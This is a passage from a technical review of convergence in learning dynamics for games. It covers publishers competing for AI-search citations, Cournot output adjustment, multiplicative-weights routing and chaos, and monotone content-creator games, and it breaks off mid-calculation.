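Publishers did best under softmax and worst under winner-takes-all, which forced them to make extreme changes. Users generally did better under winner-takes-all. When the platform contributed some knowledge of its own, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations than the other two rules, even though almost no runs converged. With five publishers and no platform knowledge, it still gave the most relevant citations, but its answers were less relevant than those of the other rules.

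A platform's own knowledge keeps its answer close to the question, so publishers who compete to make their documents more like the answer also bring them closer to the question. Without that knowledge, the answer they compete to match is built entirely from their own documents.

Answers became more relevant when $k$ rose from 1 to 2, but less relevant as it rose further, because the platform was then drawing on documents farther from the question. With $k = n$, the most stable choice, the platform uses even the least relevant document. The best combination of rule and $k$ therefore depends on how much weight a designer gives to each kind of welfare. Winner-takes-all with a small $k$ tends to be best when publishers' welfare gets little weight, and softmax with a larger $k$ when it gets a lot. The linear rule is best for more balanced weights.

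These results seem to contradict the finding of Madmon and colleagues that instability harms users in web search. Much of the difference may come from the choice of $\beta$. In the web search simulations, softmax gave users better results than winner-takes-all when $\beta$ was 5 or 10, but not when it was 1. Dekel and colleagues tested no value above 2. A softmax rule with a higher $\beta$ might therefore combine stability with relevant citations in AI-generated answers too, unless it started to produce cycles.

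### How close the model is to real AI search

In the model, publishers know the question, the platform's rule and everyone's documents. Reinman and colleagues point out that publishers who do not know the ranking function are playing a Bayesian game, in which they must act on their beliefs about that function. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the market would be more stable if publishers knew less.

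Real publishers know far less than those in the model. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 AI answers to commercial questions over 90 days, then asked the engines the same questions again to observe their searches. ChatGPT rewrote each question into about four search queries. When it received the same question twice in one day, the two sets of queries overlapped by only 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. A publisher who loses a citation may therefore be unable to tell whether a rival improved or the search changed. For the same reason, turnover in citations is not evidence that publishers are cycling.

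In the measurements, ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question and cited 3, which supports the assumption that $k$ is smaller than $n$. But it cited only pages that its search had returned. In the model, a publisher can earn citations even if the platform did not use its document, as publisher 1 does throughout the eight-move cycle. If only selected documents could earn citations, publisher 1 would gain nothing by moving from one end to the other, and that cycle would break. Such a rule could also create new instability, because a small edit that brought a document into the selection would be worth much more.

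Matching users' questions closely does seem to help a page get cited. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that a one-standard-deviation improvement in how well a page's best paragraph matched users' questions was associated with 15.5% more citations. But all the page features they measured together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a website, while whether ChatGPT's search retrieved the page, and how high the page ranked, explained 32%.

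An average is also a crude approximation of a language model. It does not depend on the order of the documents, but in an experiment by Chen and Koudas, the model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. In the averaging model, the platform's knowledge $z$ only shifts the answer. But ChatGPT included a brand in its search queries in 67% of cases if it already associated the brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise, so its knowledge also affected which documents it found.

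Other researchers have tested competition with real text and language models. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), the first publishers to rewrite their pages for AI search gained visibility, but their advantage shrank towards zero as everyone adopted the same method. The model's citation chances behave similarly, because they always add up to 1. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that tests with a single publisher cannot predict equilibrium outcomes.

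Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, come closer to modelling a strategic reply. They give a publisher 15 rewriting methods, such as adding statistics or quotations, which it can combine in 32,768 ways. Their program searches for the combination that earns one document the most prominence in an answer, given the other four documents. On the original documents, their trained system raised that document's share from 20% to 33% with one language model. When they rewrote up to four competitors' documents in advance, their method's advantage declined more slowly than that of the alternatives. But the competitors never respond to the new rewrite, so the experiment approximates one best response rather than a sequence.

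*CHASE* (2026) simulates repeated rewriting in six subject areas, using one language model to rank documents and another to revise them. Over time, the features the ranking rewarded became less aligned with quality as judged by a third model, and the pattern of change varied greatly between subjects. Dekel and colleagues' utility function has no separate term for quality, so their measures would miss this kind of harm. *CHASE* keeps its ranking model fixed, though, and does not test what happens when publishers' edits also change the answer they are trying to match.

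## Firms adjusting output on a grid or along a gradient

In the publishers' games, the ranking rule, the size of the steps and the number of competitors all affect whether play settles, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the move rule. This is easier in Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms, because we can keep the game fixed, change only how the firms adjust their output, and calculate exactly when they converge.

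Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product. Firm $i$ produces $q_i$ at a cost of $c$ per unit. If the firms produce $Q$ in total, the price is $a - bQ$, so firm $i$ earns

$$u_i(q) = q_i\,(a - c - bQ).$$

For the examples, let $b = 1$ and $a - c = 12$. A single firm would produce 6 and earn 36. In equilibrium, two firms each produce 4 and earn 16, while three firms each produce 3 and earn 9.

This game has an exact potential:

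$$P(q) = (a-c)\sum_i q_i \;-\; b\sum_i q_i^2 \;-\; b\sum_{i<j} q_i q_j.$$

To check this, multiply out firm $i$'s profit, which gives $(a-c)q_i - bq_i^2 - bq_i\sum_{j\neq i}q_j$. These are exactly the terms of $P$ that contain $q_i$, so a change in $q_i$ changes both by the same amount. The potential is strictly concave and has its only maximum at the game's only equilibrium, where every firm produces

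$$q^* = \frac{a-c}{b(n+1)}.$$

Like Rosenthal's potential, this one does not measure welfare, as Ermoliev and Flåm (1997) point out in *Learning in Potential Games*. If two firms each produce 3 units instead of 4, their joint profit rises from 32 to 36, but the potential falls from 48 to 45.

### One firm at a time

Firm $i$'s best response is

$$q_i = \frac{a - c - b\sum_{j \ne i} q_j}{2b}.$$

Suppose three firms start at zero output and take turns. The first moves to 6, the second to 3 and the third to 1.5. In the next round they move to 3.75, 3.375 and 2.4375, close to the equilibrium output of 3 each.

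Firms that take turns like this converge, however many there are. Profit is a parabola in the firm's own output, so a best response that changes output by $d$ raises profit, and therefore the potential, by $bd^2$. Since the potential has a maximum, the squared moves have a finite sum, so the moves shrink to zero. Ermoliev and Flåm prove convergence to equilibrium for a wide class of potential games, provided that every firm moves in each round, in an order that can change from round to round.

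A firm can follow its profit gradient without calculating its best response. Its marginal profit equals $2b$ times its distance from the best response, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ covers a fraction $2b\eta$ of that distance. If the fraction is between 1 and 2, the firm overshoots but still ends up closer than it started, so its profit rises. Every gradient step with $\eta < 1/b$ is therefore a better response if the other firms keep their output fixed. This limit does not depend on the number of firms.

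### All firms at once

Now let every firm best-respond to the others' previous outputs at the same time. Let $e_i$ be the gap between firm $i$'s output and $q^*$, and let $E$ be the sum of these gaps. The best-response formula gives each firm a new gap of $-(E - e_i)/2$. Adding these up gives

$$E^{t+1} = -\frac{n-1}{2}\,E^t,$$

while the difference between any two firms' outputs halves in size each round. With two firms, the total gap also halves each round, so they converge. With three, it changes sign but keeps its size, so total output oscillates forever. With four, it grows by half each round. If four firms all start at 2.5, slightly above their equilibrium output of 2.4, they move to 2.25, then 2.625, then about 2.06.

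Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit this result to a 1960 paper by Theocharis, but Puu (2008) notes that Tord Palander had presented much of the argument at a conference in 1936. The instability arises because all the firms respond to the same shortage or glut, and each ignores the others' responses.

Smaller steps can prevent it. Under simultaneous gradient play,

$$q_i^{t+1} = q_i^t + \eta\,(a - c - bq_i^t - bQ^t),$$

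and adding up the gaps gives

$$E^{t+1} = \big(1 - \eta b(n+1)\big)E^t.$$

The difference between two firms' outputs is multiplied by $1 - \eta b$. Both multipliers lie between $-1$ and 1 exactly when

$$\eta < \frac{2}{b(n+1)}.$$

Theocharis's result is a special case. A gradient step with $\eta = 1/(2b)$ reaches the best response, and $1/(2b)$ is below the limit only if $n$ is less than 3.

The limit falls as firms are added because the same step taken by every firm changes the price more when there are more of them. Convergence also slows. The best fixed step for arbitrary starting outputs is $2/(b(n+2))$, which multiplies the largest remaining error by $n/(n+2)$ each round. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 13 rounds with ten firms and 117 with a hundred.

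In continuous time, firms adjust output at a rate equal to their marginal profit and see every change as it happens. The gap between total output and its equilibrium level then shrinks as $e^{-b(n+1)t}$, and the differences between firms' outputs shrink as $e^{-bt}$, so gradient play converges for any number of firms. It also converges if some firms adjust faster than others, because the potential keeps rising until every firm's marginal profit is zero.

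| Move rule | Converges when | With ten firms and $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, one firm at a time | Always | Yes |
| Gradient step, one firm at a time | $\eta < 1/b$ | $\eta$ below 1 |
| Best response, all at once | $n = 2$ | No |
| Gradient step, all at once | $\eta < 2/(b(n+1))$ | $\eta$ below 0.18 |
| Gradient play in continuous time | Always | Yes |

Adjustment costs have the same effect as smaller steps. If changing output by $d$ costs a firm $\alpha d^2$, its best move covers only a fraction $b/(b+\alpha)$ of the distance to what would be its best response without that cost. By the calculation above, simultaneous moves then converge if $\alpha > b(n-3)/4$. For seven firms, this condition is $\alpha > b$.

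Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, find a similar difference between continuous and simultaneous adjustment when each player responds to a weighted sum of their neighbours' actions. Simultaneous best responses converge if the matrix of these weights has a norm below 1. A condition on the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, with some further assumptions, guarantees convergence for continuous-time best response but not for simultaneous best responses. In Cournot competition, every firm responds to every other with weight one half. The matrix then has norm $(n-1)/2$, which is below 1 only for two firms, but its smallest eigenvalue is $-1/2$ for any number of firms.

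### The bar on negative output

These calculations allow negative outputs. Real firms cannot produce less than zero, so a firm whose formula gives a negative number produces nothing.

Barring negative outputs does not affect convergence below the limits. Replacing negative outputs with zero never increases the distance between two output profiles, so a rule that brings every profile closer to equilibrium without the bar still does so with it.

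Above the limits, the bar on negative output stops the swings from growing forever. The four firms that started at 2.5 eventually produce so much that each one's best response is zero. With its rivals producing nothing, each firm then produces the monopoly output, 6, and then they all return to zero. *Rational expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis problem* (Puu, 2006) also finds that firms end in a two-period cycle when they expect their rivals to repeat their last output. Under gradient play above the limit, firms that start with equal outputs away from equilibrium alternate between 0 and $\eta(a-c)$.

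Average output in these cycles is not a reliable estimate of equilibrium output. Four firms that alternate between 0 and 6 each produce 3 on average, but the equilibrium output is 2.4 per firm.

The bar on negative output can also make an equilibrium more stable if firms have different costs. Suppose ten firms compete, but high costs keep seven of them out of the market at equilibrium. Only the other three adjust their output near the equilibrium, so the step size limit for simultaneous gradient steps there is $2/(4b)$ instead of $2/(11b)$.

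### Output on a grid

Firms often produce in batches, so suppose output must be a multiple of some amount $g$. A firm only has to check one batch more and one batch less to know whether it can improve. Because profit is concave in the firm's own output, each extra batch adds less profit than the one before. If one more batch doesn't raise profit, two more won't either, and the same is true of cuts. A firm that can change output by only one batch at a time therefore stops only at a best response among the multiples of $g$.

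This is exact if firms make every profitable move. If they ignore gains of up to $\varepsilon$, a firm may be able to gain up to $k\varepsilon$ by changing its output by $k$ batches, even though it would gain at most $\varepsilon$ by changing it by one.

The grid can also add equilibria. Take two firms with $b = 1$, $a - c = 3$ and batches of one unit.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
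| 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |

With continuous outputs, the only equilibrium is $(1,1)$. On the grid, $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ are also equilibria. At $(0,2)$, the first firm earns 0 and would still earn 0 if it produced one unit. The second earns 2 and would still earn 2 if it cut its output to one. Any other change by either firm would lower its profit, so neither has a better response.

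These extra equilibria depend on ties. If the second firm cut its output to one, its profit would not change, but the first firm would then enter the market and play would reach $(1,1)$. Where play stops can also depend on how a firm breaks a tie. If both firms start at zero and the second moves first, outputs of one and two are equally good for it. Play stops immediately if it chooses two but continues to $(1,1)$ if it chooses one.

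Other grids add equilibria even without ties in profit. Suppose ten firms have $b = 1$, $a - c = 38.5$ and batches of one unit, so each firm's output in the continuous equilibrium is 3.5. If five firms produce 3 and five produce 4, the small firms earn 10.5 each and the large ones 14. A small firm would earn 10 by producing 4 and 9 by producing 2. A large firm would earn 13.5 by producing 3 and 12.5 by producing 5. No firm can improve its profit, and any five firms can be the large ones, so the game has 252 equilibria. The order in which the firms move determines which five earn more.

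All 252 grid equilibria have a total output of 35, the same as the continuous equilibrium. In any grid equilibrium where every firm produces something, total output is within $g$ of its continuous equilibrium level, however many firms there are, and each firm's output is within $2g$ of its own continuous equilibrium level. Each firm at a grid equilibrium is within $g/2$ of its continuous best response, so it could gain at most $bg^2/4$ by leaving the grid. Halving the batch size divides this bound by four.

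### Curved demand and other aggregative games

The exact potential depends on linear demand. If the price is a curved function $p(Q)$, the effect of firm $j$'s output on firm $i$'s marginal profit is $p'(Q) + q_i\,p''(Q)$, and the reverse effect has $q_j$ in place of $q_i$. These effects differ when the firms produce different amounts, so the game fails the same test for an exact potential as the selective AI platform.

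The game is still aggregative, meaning each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the sum of all actions. *Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) studies random better responses in such games. In each period, a randomly chosen player tries a random action and keeps it if it raises their payoff. Players do not need to know their own payoff function or what the others are doing.

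Dindoš and Mezzetti assume that the gap between price and marginal cost shrinks as a firm produces more, which is true for linear demand and constant costs. Actions are strategic substitutes if players want to do less when others do more, as in linear Cournot competition, and strategic complements if they want to do more. Under their assumption, Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that play converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 if, near every equilibrium that is stable in a related continuous-time process, actions are either substitutes for all players or complements for all players. The theorem also excludes some borderline games.

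The proof uses a continuous-time process in which each firm moves towards the output that it would find optimal given the current total. Adding up these movements gives an equation in which the total is the only unknown, so the total cannot cycle and must either keep rising or keep falling until it settles. Random improvements eventually happen to follow this process closely enough to bring play near an equilibrium. If the players' responses all have the same sign, play then stays there.

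Play may never settle when the players' best responses slope in opposite directions. Dindoš and Mezzetti construct a game in which two players choose numbers from −2 to 2 and the only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Player 1's best response falls as player 2's number rises, while player 2's best response rises steeply with player 1's number. With a slope of 50, player 2's best response to 0.01 is 0.5, so a tiny deviation by player 1 can send player 2 far from equilibrium. If player 2's response is steep enough, random better responses almost never converge, and play keeps returning to every part of the square of possible choices.

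Random improvement does converge in the same game when it is played on a grid. Dindoš and Mezzetti prove that almost all aggregative games of their type are weakly acyclic, so random improvement reaches an equilibrium in finite time on a fine enough grid that includes the original equilibria. But in the game with opposite responses, the average time to reach equilibrium goes to infinity as the grid gets finer. A coarse grid can therefore hide the instability, as it did with the manufacturers' prices.

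Finite games with strategic complements are weakly acyclic. Suppose that each player has $m$ ordered actions and a single best response to whatever the others do. Let players move up to their best responses, one at a time, until nobody wants to move up. Then let them move down in the same way. A downward move never raises another player's best response, so nobody wants to go back up, and the process ends at an equilibrium. With $n$ players, it takes at most $2n(m-1)$ moves.

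*Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games* (Kukushkin, 2017) extends such results to games with infinitely many actions and discontinuous payoffs. It covers games in which improvements cannot cycle, games with strategic complements, and aggregative games in which best responses move consistently in one direction. Under the paper's conditions, some finite improvement path leads from any profile to within any chosen distance of the set of equilibria.

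He builds a finite game inside the infinite one. He assumes that around any profile that is not an equilibrium, some finite list of moves includes an improvement for some player at every nearby profile. Because the set of profiles is compact, finitely many such lists suffice for all profiles outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibria. A finite game that includes all the listed moves has no equilibrium outside that neighbourhood, since one of the moves would be an improvement there. In the three classes, an improvement path in a suitable finite game reaches an equilibrium, which must therefore be close to an equilibrium of the original game.

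One application is Bertrand competition, in which firms set prices instead of outputs and the firm with the lowest price serves the whole market. Kukushkin shows that improvements cannot cycle if firms have constant unit costs and may not sell below cost, unlike in the manufacturers' game with loyal customers. If at least two firms share the lowest cost, Kukushkin's theorem guarantees a path to near equilibrium, but firms need not take it. Two firms could undercut each other by smaller and smaller amounts forever with prices still well above cost, like the publishers who kept moving to the midpoint of the other two documents.

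### Rounding and the choice of equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, rounding to a grid can influence which one players reach. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004), in *Equilibrium selection in supermodular games with mean payoff technologies*, study a population in which each player best-responds to the average action of the others and occasionally makes a random mistake. The average can fall between two grid points, so the model needs a rule for rounding the best response. As mistakes become rare, the population spends almost all its time at certain equilibria, often just one.

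In games where players want to match the average, every action is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Earlier work by Hansen and Kaarbøe found that any of these equilibria can be the one that survives in the long run, depending on the rounding rule. If the average is 3.4, for example, rounding down moves everyone to 3 and rounding up moves them to 4.

Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe prove that rounding has no such effect on a fine enough grid if the game has strict strategic complements, a continuous best-response function and finitely many equilibria. Under these conditions, the best response away from an equilibrium is far enough above or below the average that a small rounding error cannot reverse the direction players move.

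The theorem assumes that the grid contains all the original equilibria and adds no new ones. Bertrand competition violates this assumption because a grid adds an equilibrium at the lowest price above cost, where undercutting would leave no profit. The theorem does not cover Cournot firms with linear demand either, since their outputs are substitutes.

### Congestion games with everyone learning at once

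The overshooting that destabilises Cournot firms also occurs in road traffic, even though every congestion game has a potential. Researchers have studied it mainly for multiplicative weights, a popular learning rule. Each driver gives every road a probability. After each trip, the driver multiplies each probability by a factor that decreases with the road's expected cost $C$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor is $1 - \epsilon C$ in the linear version and $(1-\epsilon)^C$ in the exponential version, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate.

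Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that these two versions behave very differently. Under the linear version, the expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls at every step until play stops changing, even though all drivers update at once. Drivers can have different learning rates, as long as $1 - \epsilon C$ stays positive for every possible cost. If the rule's resting points are isolated and every road starts with a positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which may be mixed.

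The proof relies on an inequality that Leonard Baum and John Eagon proved in the 1960s. It concerns a procedure for polynomials with no negative coefficients whose variables form groups that each add up to 1. The procedure multiplies every variable by the polynomial's slope in that variable, then rescales each group to add up to 1 again. This increases the polynomial's value unless the variables stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct such a polynomial by subtracting the expected potential from a constant. Its slope for a given road is $1/\epsilon - C$, so the Baum–Eagon procedure is exactly the linear learning rule.

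The exponential version can cycle with only two drivers and two identical roads. Suppose a road costs 1/2 for one driver and 1 for two, and both drivers start with the same probability $x$ of taking the first road. With $\epsilon = 1 - e^{-10}$, almost every starting value leads to a cycle in which both drivers take the first road with probability 14.5% in one round and 85.5% in the next. With the same $\epsilon$, the linear version moves both probabilities almost exactly to 50% in one round from most starting values. The exponential version reacts far more strongly because, at a cost of 1/2, its factor is about 0.007, compared with about 0.5 for the linear version.

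If one road is 40% slower than the other at every load, and $\epsilon = 1 - e^{-40}$, the exponential version produces a cycle of three rounds. A theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke shows that it then has cycles of every length and is chaotic. Chaos in their sense means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

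Such learning rates are extreme, but large populations can become unstable at small ones. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a continuous mass of drivers with total demand $N$ and two roads whose delays are proportional to their loads. Let $x$ be the share on the first road and $s$ its equilibrium share. If we choose units in which the two delay coefficients add up to 1, each round of the exponential rule gives

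$$\ln\frac{x^{t+1}}{1-x^{t+1}} = \ln\frac{x^t}{1-x^t} - \kappa\,(x^t - s), \qquad \kappa = N\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Near equilibrium, this multiplies the gap $x - s$ by $1 - \kappa s(1-s)$. As in Cournot competition, the equilibrium becomes unstable when the multiplier falls below $-1$, which happens when

$$\kappa > \frac{2}{s(1-s)}.$$

For two identical roads the limit is 8, so with a learning rate of 1%, play becomes unstable once demand exceeds about 796. Above the limit, play from almost every start approaches a cycle of two rounds and never becomes chaotic. If the equilibrium split is uneven, Chotibut and colleagues prove that chaos always appears at high enough demand. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) analyzes a game with an equilibrium share of 7/30. The equilibrium becomes unstable at a step size of about 3.73, and at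 a step size of 7 the existence of a cycle of three rounds implies that play is chaotic. Play can still settle into a regular cycle at some step sizes between chaotic ones.

The average share on each road still converges to equilibrium, even under chaos. Summing the equation above over $T$ rounds cancels all the logarithms except the first and last, so the sum of the gaps $x^t - s$ is the difference between those two, divided by $\kappa$. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share eventually stays within fixed bounds away from 0 and 1, so this difference is bounded. Dividing by $T$ gives the average gap, which therefore shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. This argument fails for Cournot firms whose output hits the lower limit of zero, because the limit cuts some of their moves short and the terms no longer cancel.

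Average travel costs do not converge to their equilibrium level. With linear delays, the ratio of the average total cost to the equilibrium cost is

$$1 + \frac{\text{variance of } x}{s(1-s)}.$$

For identical roads and $\kappa = 10$, the share of drivers on one road alternates between 14.5% and 85.5%, so the average split is even but the average cost is about 50% above equilibrium. As demand grows, nearly everyone switches roads together each round, and the average cost approaches twice its equilibrium value. Drivers' average regret, which is their extra cost compared with always taking the better of the two roads, equals $N$ times the variance of the share, so it doesn't vanish either. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) generalises the pattern. Quantities that are linear in the share average out to their equilibrium values,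 while convex ones, such as total travel cost, average out at or above them.

The instability also occurs under learning rules other than multiplicative weights. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) extends the analysis to a broader family of rules. According to *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026), chaos persists when drivers have different learning rates or adapt them over time. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that projected gradient steps can become chaotic too. With identical roads whose delays grow as the $k$-th power of the load, average cost can reach $2^k$ times the optimum (16 times at $k = 4$), because putting everyone on one road doubles its load.

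Piliouras and colleagues point out that the usual convergence guarantees rely on dividing the learning rate by the highest possible congestion. Drivers in a large population then barely react to the delays they experience. A learning rate that shrinks over time also restores convergence if demand stays fixed, but the rate may take a very long time to become small enough. With two identical roads, a demand of 10,000 and a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, the equilibrium remains unstable for about the first 1.6 million rounds.

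## Content creators who follow the slope of their utility

Cournot firms that adjust their output gradually converge because their game has a potential. Games in which content creators compete for exposure usually have no potential, but in some of them the creators still reach equilibrium by following the slope of their own utility. The proof tracks the creators' distance from equilibrium instead of the increase in a potential.

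### Sharing exposure in proportion to a score

Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, return to the web publishers' game with several queries at once. The search engine gives each document a positive score $g$ that falls with its distance from the query, and shares exposure in proportion to the scores:

$$r_i(x; x^*) = \frac{g(d(x_i, x^*))}{\sum_j g(d(x_j, x^*))}.$$

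A publisher's utility is its average share of the exposure over the queries, minus the usual penalty $\lambda_i\, d(x_i, x_i^0)$ for moving away from its initial document. For example, if $g(t) = 2 - t$, a document at the query scores 2 and a document at distance 1 scores 1, so the first gets two thirds of the exposure. The softmax rule uses $g(t) = e^{-\beta t}$.

The publishers learn by trying to keep their regret low. Regret compares what a player earned over $T$ rounds with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others:

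$$\mathrm{Reg}_i^T = \max_{y \in X_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(y, x_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(x^t).$$

A publisher that earned 50 over 100 rounds, but could have earned 60 by posting the same document every round, has a regret of 10. A learning rule is no-regret if regret per round shrinks to zero. Madmon and colleagues argue that no-regret learning suits the experts whom publishers hire to improve their rankings, because clients judge them in hindsight.

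A game is concave if each player's utility is concave in that player's own action. Eyal Even-Dar, Yishay Mansour and Uri Nadav defined a narrower class in 2009. A game is socially concave if

- some weighted sum of all the players' utilities, with positive weights, is concave in the whole profile;
- each player's utility is convex in the actions of the other players.

In their main theorem, Madmon and colleagues prove that three statements are equivalent for proportional rules of this kind: the score function $g$ is concave, every game under the rule is concave, and every game under the rule is socially concave.

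Suppose first that $g$ is concave. The shares always add up to 1, so the publishers' total utility, which is 1 minus their penalties, is concave. For the second condition, fix publisher $i$'s document and call its score $C$. Its share is $C/(C+h)$, where $h$ is the total score of the others. A concave decreasing function of distance is concave in the document, so $h$ is concave in the others' documents. Since $C/(C+h)$ is convex and decreasing in $h$, the share is convex in the others' documents. Even-Dar and colleagues had already proved that every socially concave game is concave.

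If $g$ curves upwards somewhere, a publisher's share can too. When many rivals are exactly at the query, one publisher hardly affects the total score, so its share is almost proportional to $g$. A penalty that is linear in distance cannot cancel this upward curve, so the game is not concave.

Softmax therefore fails the test, as the case of a single rival at the query shows. The theorem is about what a rule guarantees in every game, so a particular softmax game may still be concave. For example, with two publishers on a line and squared distance, the game is always concave at $\beta = 1$ but not at $\beta = 5$.

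### The average document converges

Even-Dar and colleagues proved that in a socially concave game, the average of all the profiles played is an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ proportional to the players' regret per round. For the publishers,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j \mathrm{Reg}_j^T.$$

If three publishers each have a regret of 2 after 1,000 rounds, their average documents form a 0.006-equilibrium.

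The proof uses both halves of the definition. Suppose a publisher considers switching to some document $y$ while every other publisher posts its average document. Because the publisher's utility is convex in the others' documents, $y$ earns no more against their averages than it would have earned, on average, against their actual documents. That is at most what the publisher actually earned per round plus its regret per round. Because total utility is concave, the publishers together earn at least as much from their average documents as they did per round. The publishers' largest possible gains from switching therefore add up to at most $\varepsilon$. None of these gains is negative, so no single publisher can gain more than $\varepsilon$.

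This result does not cover the last iterate. Madmon and colleagues suggest that publishers could use it by learning for a limited time and then permanently posting their average document. The publishers need to stop at similar times. If one of the three publishers in the example stops ten rounds early and $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound rises from 0.006 to 0.021.

In the simulations with concave scores, both the documents themselves and their averages converged. The publishers used a learning rule whose regret grows only logarithmically in concave games. Scores that shared exposure more evenly were better for publishers but worse for users. They also slowed convergence because their gradients were smaller.

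With softmax, play also settled, but regret often grew in proportion to time, especially when $\beta$ was large. If a publisher's regret keeps growing at a steady rate after play settles, that publisher would do better with a different document while the others keep theirs. The runs with steadily growing regret therefore settled at profiles that were not equilibria.

### Rosen's condition and monotone games

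J. Ben Rosen introduced concave games in 1965. Besides proving that an equilibrium exists under the standard conditions, he found a further condition under which there is only one. Put all the players' gradients together into a joint gradient,

$$v(x) = \big(\nabla_{x_1} u_1(x), \dots, \nabla_{x_n} u_n(x)\big).$$

Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, requires that for any two different profiles $x$ and $x'$,

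$$\langle x' - x,\; v(x') - v(x)\rangle < 0,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. As the players move from $x$ to $x'$, their joint gradient changes against the direction of the move. Rosen also allows a fixed positive weight on each player's gradient.

A monotone game satisfies the condition with $\le 0$ in place of $< 0$. A strongly monotone game has a constant $m > 0$ such that the left side is at most $-m\|x'-x\|^2$.

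Even strict concavity in each player's own action does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose two creators both have the utility $-(x_1 - x_2)^2$, so each wants to match the other. Every profile in which they match is an equilibrium. Madmon and colleagues credit Rosen with the claim that strictly concave games have unique equilibria. That claim is too strong, but their conclusion about publishers is still correct.

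To see why, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $v$. A smooth game is monotone if $J + J^{\mathsf T}$ has no positive eigenvalues at any profile. In any smooth game,

$$J + J^{\mathsf T} = H + \sum_i A_i - \sum_i C_i.$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of total utility, $A_i$ those of $u_i$ in player $i$'s own action, and $C_i$ those of $u_i$ in the others' actions, with zeros everywhere else. If the game is socially concave with equal weights, $H$ and $A_i$ have no positive eigenvalues and $C_i$ has no negative ones, so the game is monotone. When the penalty uses squared distance divided by the number of dimensions $k$, it makes $H$ and the sum of the $A_i$ negative definite. The publishers' game is then strongly monotone with $m = 2\lambda/k$, so it has only one equilibrium.

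Creators who choose how much to produce provide another example. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, model creators who share each user's attention in proportion to their output, weighted by how well the platform thinks they suit that user. In the simplest case, two creators produce $x_1$ and $x_2$, and creator $i$ earns

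$$\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2} - c\,x_i.$$

If creator 1 produces more than creator 2, more output from creator 2 makes creator 1 want to produce more, while more output from creator 1 makes creator 2 want to produce less. These two effects are equal and opposite, so they rule out an exact potential, but they cancel in $J + J^{\mathsf T}$. Only the negative effect of each creator's output on their own marginal gain remains, so the game satisfies Rosen's condition. Both creators produce $1/(4c)$ in equilibrium. The paper proves that a unique equilibrium always exists, even with many users and convex costs.

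In continuous time, strong monotonicity gives a short proof of convergence. Suppose every player's action changes at a rate equal to their gradient, and let $x^*$ be an equilibrium where $v(x^*) = 0$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x - x^*\|^2 = 2\langle x - x^*, v(x) - v(x^*)\rangle \le -2m\|x-x^*\|^2,$$

so the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$. In a game that is only monotone, the same calculation shows that the distance never grows, but it may never shrink either.

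### How long a step can be

With finite steps, the players may overshoot. Suppose $v$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that $\|v(x') - v(x)\| \le L\|x'-x\|$ for all profiles. After a step of size $\eta$ from $x$ to $x^+ = x + \eta\,v(x)$,

$$\|x^+ - x^*\|^2 = \|x-x^*\|^2 + 2\eta\langle x-x^*, v(x)\rangle + \eta^2\|v(x)\|^2 \le (1 - 2\eta m + \eta^2L^2)\,\|x-x^*\|^2.$$

The factor is below 1, and play converges, if

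$$\eta < \frac{2m}{L^2}.$$

The step size $\eta = m/L^2$ gives the best guarantee, with each step multiplying the squared distance to equilibrium by at most $1 - m^2/L^2$. Projecting back to the allowed set does not weaken this bound, just as barring negative output does not weaken the bound for Cournot firms.

Take two creators who each choose a number. Creator 1 wants to resemble creator 2, who wants to be different, and both prefer to stay near zero. Their utilities are $-\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy$ and $-\tfrac12y^2 - 2xy$, so the joint gradient is

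$$v(x,y) = (-x+2y,\; -2x-y).$$

The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$. Multiplying out gives $\langle (x,y), v\rangle = -(x^2+y^2)$ and $\|v\|^2 = 5(x^2+y^2)$, so $m = 1$, $L = \sqrt5$ and the limit is $2/5 = 0.4$. Here the bound is exact, because every step multiplies the squared distance by exactly $1 - 2\eta + 5\eta^2$:

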